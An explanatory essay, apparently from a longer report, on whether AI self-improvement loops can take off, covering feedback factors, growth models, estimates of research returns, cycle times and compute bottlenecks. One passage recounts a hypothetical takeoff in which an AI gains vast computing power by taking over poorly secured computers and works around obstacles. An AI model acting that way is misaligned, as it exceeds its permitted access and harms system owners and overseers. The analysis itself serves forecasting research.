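| Benchmark | First agent | Separate branches | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Sharing also helped with repairs. The group system fixed bugs in an agent's scaffold in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for separate branches. Part of the rise from the first agent's scores came from the researchers' switch partway through from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both systems switched after producing the same number of agents, so the switch doesn't explain the difference between them. But they also chose parents in different ways, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have used different amounts of computing to produce the same number of agents, since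 each agent in the group system has more material to work through.

The agents in this experiment started from the same scaffold and ran on the same models, so they fall under the exception Yudkowsky allowed. The results show that closely related agents can gain a lot by sharing, but they are weaker evidence that rival projects with different code could do so. Still, the agents exchange text and ordinary code, which any capable language model can work with. Weng and colleagues report that the improvements carried over consistently to other GPT and Claude models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved scaffold carried over well on one benchmark but hardly at all on the other.

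### Passing on abilities through weights

A language model's weights are much harder to reuse than code. Yudkowsky's example of the apple applies almost literally, because two networks trained separately store the same concept in different patterns of numbers. Copying some of the weights from one network into the other would usually damage the network that receives them.

Distillation avoids this problem by having one model, the teacher, answer many questions and training another model, the student, to give similar answers. The two can have different sizes and designs because only the answers pass between them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model as a teacher to improve the reasoning of smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distillation can therefore spread abilities between incompatible systems, which Yudkowsky thought would be difficult. A company that sells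 access to a model also gives its rivals a chance to collect the model's answers. But the student is usually somewhat weaker than the teacher, so distillation helps others catch up more than it advances the best models.

Merging combines the weights of different models, and it works best when they were all trained from the same original. Suppose developers train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another on programming. A particular weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in the mathematics version and 0.48 in the programming version. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.54. Doing this for every weight can produce a model with both skills using very little computation. In this example, though, the two changes partly cancel out. If that happens to many important weights, the merged model may be worse at each subject than the model specialised in it.

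### What reuse costs

A reused routine has to work with the code around it. Suppose a memory search lists the best match first and its replacement lists the newest match first. A component that uses only the first result will keep running without an error message but use the wrong memories. Automatic tests will catch the mistake only if they cover that component.

Some dependencies are hidden because nobody wrote them down. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, a speed reading became too large for the space the software allowed for it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch. The code had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket never flew fast enough sideways to cause the problem. The backup guidance system on Ariane 5 ran the same software and failed in the same way.

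A self-improving AI could have a similar problem if its improver and its tests rely on the same faulty routine. Both may accept a wrong answer, and the fault will pass into later versions. Distillation can also spread faults, because a student model learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Liu and colleagues warn that changes made over many rounds can interfere with one another and gradually make a system less capable. Weak performance may also come from how several components interact, which makes it hard for the improver to tell what to fix.

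Sharing can also conflict with speed. A routine that serves ten components has to suit all of them, while a version written for one component can drop whatever that component doesn't need. The kernel in one of ForgeKernel's tests gets some of its efficiency by fusing several operations into one program, which makes the individual operations harder to reuse separately.

Google's engineers reduced the risks by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The tiling rule determines how to divide up a multiplication but can't change the underlying mathematics. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable for the job. A bad rule in either place would waste time but wouldn't produce wrong results. The limits also prevented AlphaEvolve from finding a better method of multiplication or a better way to decide which machines are suitable.

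## When one improvement pays for the next

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and a slightly better Gemini can help AlphaEvolve find its next saving. Every self-improvement loop has some such feedback. The gains fade if each improvement leads to a smaller one, but keep growing without outside help if each leads to a larger one.

### The feedback factor

Suppose programmers give an AI an improvement worth one unit, and the AI uses it to find further improvements worth *k* units. Those lead to another *k*² units, and so on. The number *k* is the feedback factor, the further improvement that one unit of improvement triggers. The total gain is:

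1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The formula works when 0 ≤ *k* < 1. Multiplying the sum by *k* removes its first term, which is 1. If the total is *S*, then *kS* = *S* − 1, so *S* = 1/(1 − *k*).

With a feedback factor of 0.5, the gains from all rounds add up to twice the first gain, and with 0.9 they add up to ten times the first gain. At 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, every round adds more than the one before.

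When *k* is just below 1, a small increase raises the total sharply. Raising *k* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20, and 0.99 gives 100. A loop can therefore multiply human work many times over and still stop once people stop working on it. It is also hard to tell from the early rounds which side of the threshold a loop is on. After five rounds, the total is 4.5 with a *k* of 0.95 and 5.5 with a *k* of 1.05. After fifty rounds, the totals are 18 and 209.

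### The first nuclear reactor

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. Each added layer of bricks raised *k* because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before they escaped.

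Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57, so the team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942, they slowly pulled one rod out in stages. After each of the first pulls, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as the sum does when *k* is below 1. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, which implies growth of about 16,000-fold.

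The feedback factor, *k*, was only 1.0006. Splitting atoms release most neutrons at once, but about 0.6% come later, when short-lived products of the split break down. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that *k* takes about 1,150 rounds with or without delayed neutrons, but the rounds are over a thousand times shorter without them. The feedback factor determines whether a chain grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the generation time, which is the length of one round.

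An AI's improvements can also be immediate, like better software, or delayed, like a better chip design. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a fast takeoff, the immediate improvements are enough to keep *k* well above 1.

He didn't offer the reactor as evidence that AI will behave like uranium, and he pointed out two differences. A pile of uranium doesn't push a cadmium rod back out, but an AI with goals may look for ways around an obstacle. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate the threshold in advance, which nobody can yet do for AI.

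### A model of growth over time

To follow the loop over months and years, several researchers have adapted a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets out the derivation. It starts with the rate at which research raises the level of technology, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

For AI, *A* is software efficiency. If it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe what holds research back:

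- λ (lambda) measures how much is left after duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they are only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time *A* doubles, the same researchers achieve only 71% of their previous percentage growth.

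With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, percentage growth slows down for ever. The result changes if AI does the research. Let *C* be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *C* · *A*, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

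If *C* stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, *c*, so:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent *p* determines the shape of the curve. Growth is exponential when *p* is 1 and faster than exponential when *p* is above 1, which happens when the returns ratio, *r* = λ/β, is above 1. Ord writes *r* for the exponent, while much of the literature uses it for the ratio. The exponent and the ratio always pass 1 together, but otherwise they usually have different values.

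The returns ratio is also the feedback factor of a fully automated loop, measured in doublings. When research labour doubles, progress speeds up, then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old pace after *r* doublings of efficiency. But if AI supplies the labour, each of those doublings also doubles the labour, which allows another *r* doublings.

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

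If β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and *p* is 1.1. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the second takes 11.2 months and the eleventh takes six. The first ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take seven and a half years.

If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.8. Each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last, so the sixth takes two years and the eleventh four. The first ten take 20 years. But feedback still helps. If the company doubled its chips once, it would get three extra doublings of efficiency (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3) before progress fell back to its pace before the purchase.

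Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Seven and a half years is slow by the usual definition, even though growth in that case is faster than exponential. But if automating research cut the first doubling to one month, the same ten doublings would take seven and a half months.

The model simplifies by assuming that λ and β never change and that AI does all the research. When *p* is above 1, efficiency in the model reaches infinity on a definite date, which can't happen in practice because each round takes some minimum time. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming smarter.

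### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate *r* without measuring λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared this method with more elaborate statistical ones in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). One case study was the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good public records of its development. They estimated an *r* of about 0.8, so if Stockfish did all its own development, its improvement would gradually slow down.

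A year later, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable conclusion about AI software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Both works draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues made in 2024, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

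Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of *r* from newer data. They assumed that efficiency triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. They also assumed that research effort triples every year, because staff numbers at the leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an *r* of 1, exactly at the threshold.

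That result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency goes into it. Cunningham and colleagues list several others. If research effort triples every year, they imply the following values of *r*:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
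| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, but AI can work on every stage, so the higher figures may be closer to what matters for self-improvement. Research effort, however, may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and efficiency isn't, *r* is lower than these figures imply.

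These estimates don't establish whether *r* is above or below 1, but they make extreme values less likely. An *r* of 0.1, for example, would mean that developers got almost nothing for their extra effort, which contradicts the record of the past decade.

### The strength of the present loop

The returns ratio describes a loop in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so today's feedback factor also depends on how much a better AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

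*k* = *r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, doubling efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points. If each point raised research effort by roughly 15%, 4.5 points would about double it. With an *r* of 1, doubling research effort produces another doubling of efficiency, so the threshold is roughly 15% per point.

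Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points comes to 9% per point, which makes *k* a little under 0.6. A loop of that strength would more than double any outside improvement but would not sustain itself.

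Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, *k* would be about 0.3. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation very loose and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

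Spending offers another way to estimate the middle quantity. A company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. Cunningham and colleagues cite older results that imply one extra point on the index is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If running AI researchers takes a fifth of a company's research budget, a point adds only 3% to 6% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of the budget. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. On this evidence, the loop is probably below the threshold, but it is moving closer as companies spend more on AI labour.

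The calculation leaves out feedback through money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that this economic feedback and the feedback between different fields of research can together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The real economy can't grow infinitely, but the simulation shows how modest automation in other sectors might push a feedback loop over the threshold. Feedback through money is slower than feedback through software because companies have to raise the money and buy the hardware.

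Improvements can also pass between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold even when every member is below it. Suppose each of two companies gets 0.7 units of further improvement from every unit of its own progress and 0.4 from every unit of the other's. Either company would level off alone, but together they have a feedback factor of 1.1. An estimate for one company can therefore be too low for the industry, especially when ideas spread as quickly as AlphaEvolve's design did.

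### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky has long argued that self-improvement should either level off or accelerate explosively. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that a soft takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". In his bond analogy, an investor who spends the interest gets the same income every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth. Human researchers with unchanging brains had already made computers improve exponentially. He thought it would be very odd for the improvement curve to keep the same shape if the improving computers took over the research.

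One reader called this a false dichotomy, because a growth rate can take any value and no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff when he also said nobody could predict the path mathematically. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth.

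The growth model gives a way to measure that gap. Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, and that at any other value growth eventually departs from the exponential, but it departs slowly when *p* is near 1. This table again assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | *r* | *p* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
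|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32% longer | 47 years |

Across this range, a 1,000-fold gain takes between five years and five decades. Even if ideas never got harder to find, it would take almost three years. The gap is therefore wide if the loop starts at this pace. The starting speed can matter as much as which side of the threshold the loop is on. If the first doubling took a month, all these times would be a twelfth as long, and even an *r* of 0.75 would give ten doublings in 20 months.

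Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that the conditions may change suddenly. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly secured computers. Even if this makes the AI only ten times as good at improving itself, the work would take five years instead of fifty. He compared the extra hardware to adding uranium to a nuclear pile, which can raise *k* above 1.

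In the growth model, however, more hardware increases the constant *c* but does not change *p*, so the loop runs faster but stays on the same side of the threshold. Burtsev's simplest model gives the same result for money, hardware and extra researchers. Yudkowsky's scenario would also require the larger scale to strengthen the feedback, for instance by letting AI take over work that people had been doing.

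A loop can also take off and then level off. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and the loop amplifies its gains while this ratio is above 1. In his reference scenario, capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current approach to AI, and the difficulty rate is 2/(1 − *x*) at capability *x*. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the ratio starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 at a capability of 0.6. Progress therefore amplifies itself for the first 60% of the way to the limit and then fades, unless a new approach to AI moves it.

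Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways the gains from using AI to improve algorithms could be limited. AI may be very good at improving some algorithms but not others, and by Amdahl's law the ones it can't improve limit the overall gain. Some algorithms also have a natural ceiling. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast also places much of its probability in the middle ground that Yudkowsky considered unlikely. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. That leaves about 40% for a burst of between three and ten years' progress, which is more than a flatline but less than the sort of explosion Yudkowsky had in mind.

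### The case from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling chip density on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

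This shows that β is above zero, but a loop can have diminishing returns and still accelerate. Chip density doubled about 20 times in the roughly four decades that Bloom and his colleagues studied. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced almost five doublings of density. If better chips had increased the number of researchers in proportion, progress would have sped up enormously. Chip research has a high *r* even though it is one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find. The Stockfish estimate is better evidence for Thorstad's conclusion because it puts *r* below 1.

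Thorstad also argues that performance tends to rise slowly as computing power grows. In many fields, each equal step up in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. Yudkowsky described an extreme version in 2013, in which *w* units of work produce an improvement of only log(*w*). An AI that invests 1,000 units gains 6.9. If it adds those 6.9 units to its investment and tries again, it gains 6.91, so reinvesting adds almost nothing.

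Yudkowsky answered by pointing to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each step in intelligence needed ten times the effort of the one before. He admitted that this was a great simplification. The comparison is also weak evidence about AI research, because evolution and AI research work so differently.

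The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a better answer. It already includes the slow returns that Thorstad describes, because each doubling of efficiency adds the same 4.5 points to their capability index. But each point raises research effort by a constant percentage, so the gains in effort compound. The loop accelerates only if that percentage is large enough, and a flattening benchmark curve can't show whether it is.

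The writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve itself. He argues from recent data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts *k* between about 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to gains from other sources. He also argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that we may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

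Naam's estimate is much lower than the figure of just under 0.6 that follows from the Anthropic survey. If the other two quantities stay the same, his range implies that AI made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. The lower figures are plausible, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. His point about resources is also sound, because staff and chips have roughly tripled every year, so steady progress so far doesn't show that AI could sustain it alone.

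However, he measures the loop's current strength, while a takeoff depends on how strong it becomes. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the effect could also shrink. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a harvesting robot that might quickly clear the low branches and then be of little use for the higher ones. In that case, a large early gain would be weak evidence that the next one will be large.

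Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far. This is consistent with a *k* of 0.2, but also with a loop that has only just passed the threshold. Burtsev calculates that such a loop would at first amplify its gains too slowly to stand out from ordinary progress. Conversely, rapid progress can come entirely from more money and chips. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each model adds to the work on the next, and how much harder that work has become, over several generations. Naam agrees that better data are needed, and says he could be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

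## What limits the speed of the loop

A loop that passes the threshold can still be slow. Real improvements arrive in rounds, whereas the growth model treats improvement as continuous, so that every gain starts helping at once. In each round, a company has to find a better training method, test it and train a new model before that model can look for the next method. The time these stages take limits the speed of the loop, and more AI labour shortens only some of them.

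### Improvement in steps

Ord argues that generation time, the time one pass through the improvement loop takes, has received too little attention. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. The sound takes time to travel from the speaker back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second.

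Discrete steps make the biggest difference when continuous growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose an AI's capability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*². If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gains arrive only at the end of each unit, capability is 2 after the first cycle, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and more than three million after the fifth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability never reaches infinity, because any finite period contains a finite number of cycles and each adds a finite amount.

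A curve has a vertical asymptote if it passes every finite level before a certain date. A loop can't produce such a curve if its generation time is fixed, or if it gets shorter but never falls below some minimum, however quickly the gains grow.

### Solomonoff's series and Ord's theorem

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose cycles keep shrinking. He imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. Each doubling would also double the speed of the AI researchers, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third half a year:

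2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and every later one takes three months. From then on, computing speed grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but only exponential.

Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a vertical asymptote in a loop that improves in steps. Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> the gain it produces. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if:

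Σ *T*<sub>*n*</sub> converges and Σ Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> diverges to +∞

The cycles must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and their total gains must grow without limit. Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the cycles last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on, their total time grows without limit, though very slowly, so there is no asymptote even if the gains are gigantic. If the first cycle lasts a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two months. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are then enough, because they also add up without limit. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on the cycles shortening fast enough, and the gains don't have to grow from one cycle to the next.

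A loop can be fast without an asymptote. If its cycles last 1, ½, ⅓ of a month and so on, the first million take just over 14 months. Ord also points out that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, without any change in the shape of the curve. A fast takeoff depends on how short the cycles can get in practice, and they don't need to approach zero.

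### How long the loops take

An AI company has several improvement loops running at once, with very different generation times.

| What the AI improves | Typical time for one cycle |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds to rewrite, often hours to test |
| Low-level code for chips | Hours to days |
| Pretraining | Months |
| Chip design | A year or more |
| Chip-making equipment | Up to decades |

In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds for scaffolds, months for pretraining and decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the finest patterns on chips. Testing slows even the shortest loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds, or roughly four hours per round.

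The fastest loops can improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of gains quickly if its model stays the same, and the experiments with self-editing agents fit this view. If most of an AI company's progress depends on cycles that last months, it can't take off by running four-hour cycles.

Most of the gain has come from the slower loops. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If pretraining efficiency also tripled each year, the combined effect was equivalent to computing power growing 15-fold a year. Measured in doublings, about 60% of that growth came from extra computing power and 40% from better algorithms. The extra power came from better chips, more chips and bigger budgets, which an AI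 can't change within a few hours.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. An intelligence explosion that used only the software loop would not need to wait for new factories, but it would lack the growth in computing power that has accompanied almost all AI progress so far.

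### Waiting for results

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them thinking, writing code and analysing results, and 10 waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the people's work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 19 days. If it works a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes almost 11. By Amdahl's law, a cycle can never run more than ten times as fast if 10% of it can't be accelerated. If waiting took up a third of the cycle, the limit would be three times as fast.

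The growth model leaves this out and puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research at any one moment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) objects that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for their experiments, and some discoveries have to come one after another.

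Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that reduce their own training time by finding better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing power to train the same model, the training run takes half as long on the same chips. If such savings were repeated often enough, the cycles would shrink much as they do in Solomonoff's series. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum well before the cycles become that short, and notes that Eth and Davidson don't suggest the savings could continue for ever.

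A company can use each saving to train an equally capable model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. The fivefold yearly growth in training computing power suggests that companies have mostly chosen better models over shorter training runs. A company trying to run the loop as fast as possible might favor shorter runs.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

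AI research needs people or AIs to think of experiments and computing power to run them. If automation provided a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they might not have enough computing power to test their ideas. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other.

The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort, *F*, with equal weight on computing power for experiments, *E*, and labour, *L*, is:

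*F* = (½*E*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for labour shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then can't exceed 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> times its original level, however many researchers there are.

| σ | Maximum speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
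| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

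In the first version, the relevant input is total computing power for research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. An explosion is then possible if the returns ratio, *r*, is above 1.

In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with more staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements,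 and an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. The assumption is especially damaging in the second version, where it keeps the number of large experiments constant. In the first version, σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. However, with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow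 a speed-up of around 300 times.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the bottleneck probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages. Sceptics had relied on estimates from other industries, such as a σ of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson objects that these studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he mentions, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times.

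He also argues that research needs experiments, not a fixed amount of computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow during an explosion. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number if the largest models grow as well. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

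Davidson gives most weight to the possibility that some ways of improving AI don't need expensive experiments. For example, researchers might learn enough from small experiments or make large gains with better scaffolds. The need for expensive experiments would stop an intelligence explosion only if it applied to every way of improving AI.

He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so the ceiling would be at least 30 times today's pace. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that, in less than a year, better software alone will have the same effect as using 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

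A bottleneck can seriously slow the loop even if it sets no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ is 1 and computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. A thousand times as many researchers then produce only ten times as much research effort, since 1,000<sup>1/3</sup> is 10. This cuts the returns ratio, *r*, to a third of its previous value and brings all of their central estimates below 1, so a loop without new chips would gradually slow down.

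Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now help more than further modelling. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and suggest that companies take a cheaper first step by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, still leaves these bottlenecks to future research.

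### Improvements that need scale

Some algorithms are more useful the more computing power a company has. A new method might be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power in a small training run and a thousandfold increase in a large one. A company with a fixed supply of chips would gain much less from it than a company whose supply is growing.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models suggested that improvements which grow with scale had made a negligible contribution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They set out to explain the earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

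The researchers first trained small language models with and without innovations from that period. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Adding estimates for innovations the researchers didn't test still left the total gain under 100 times.

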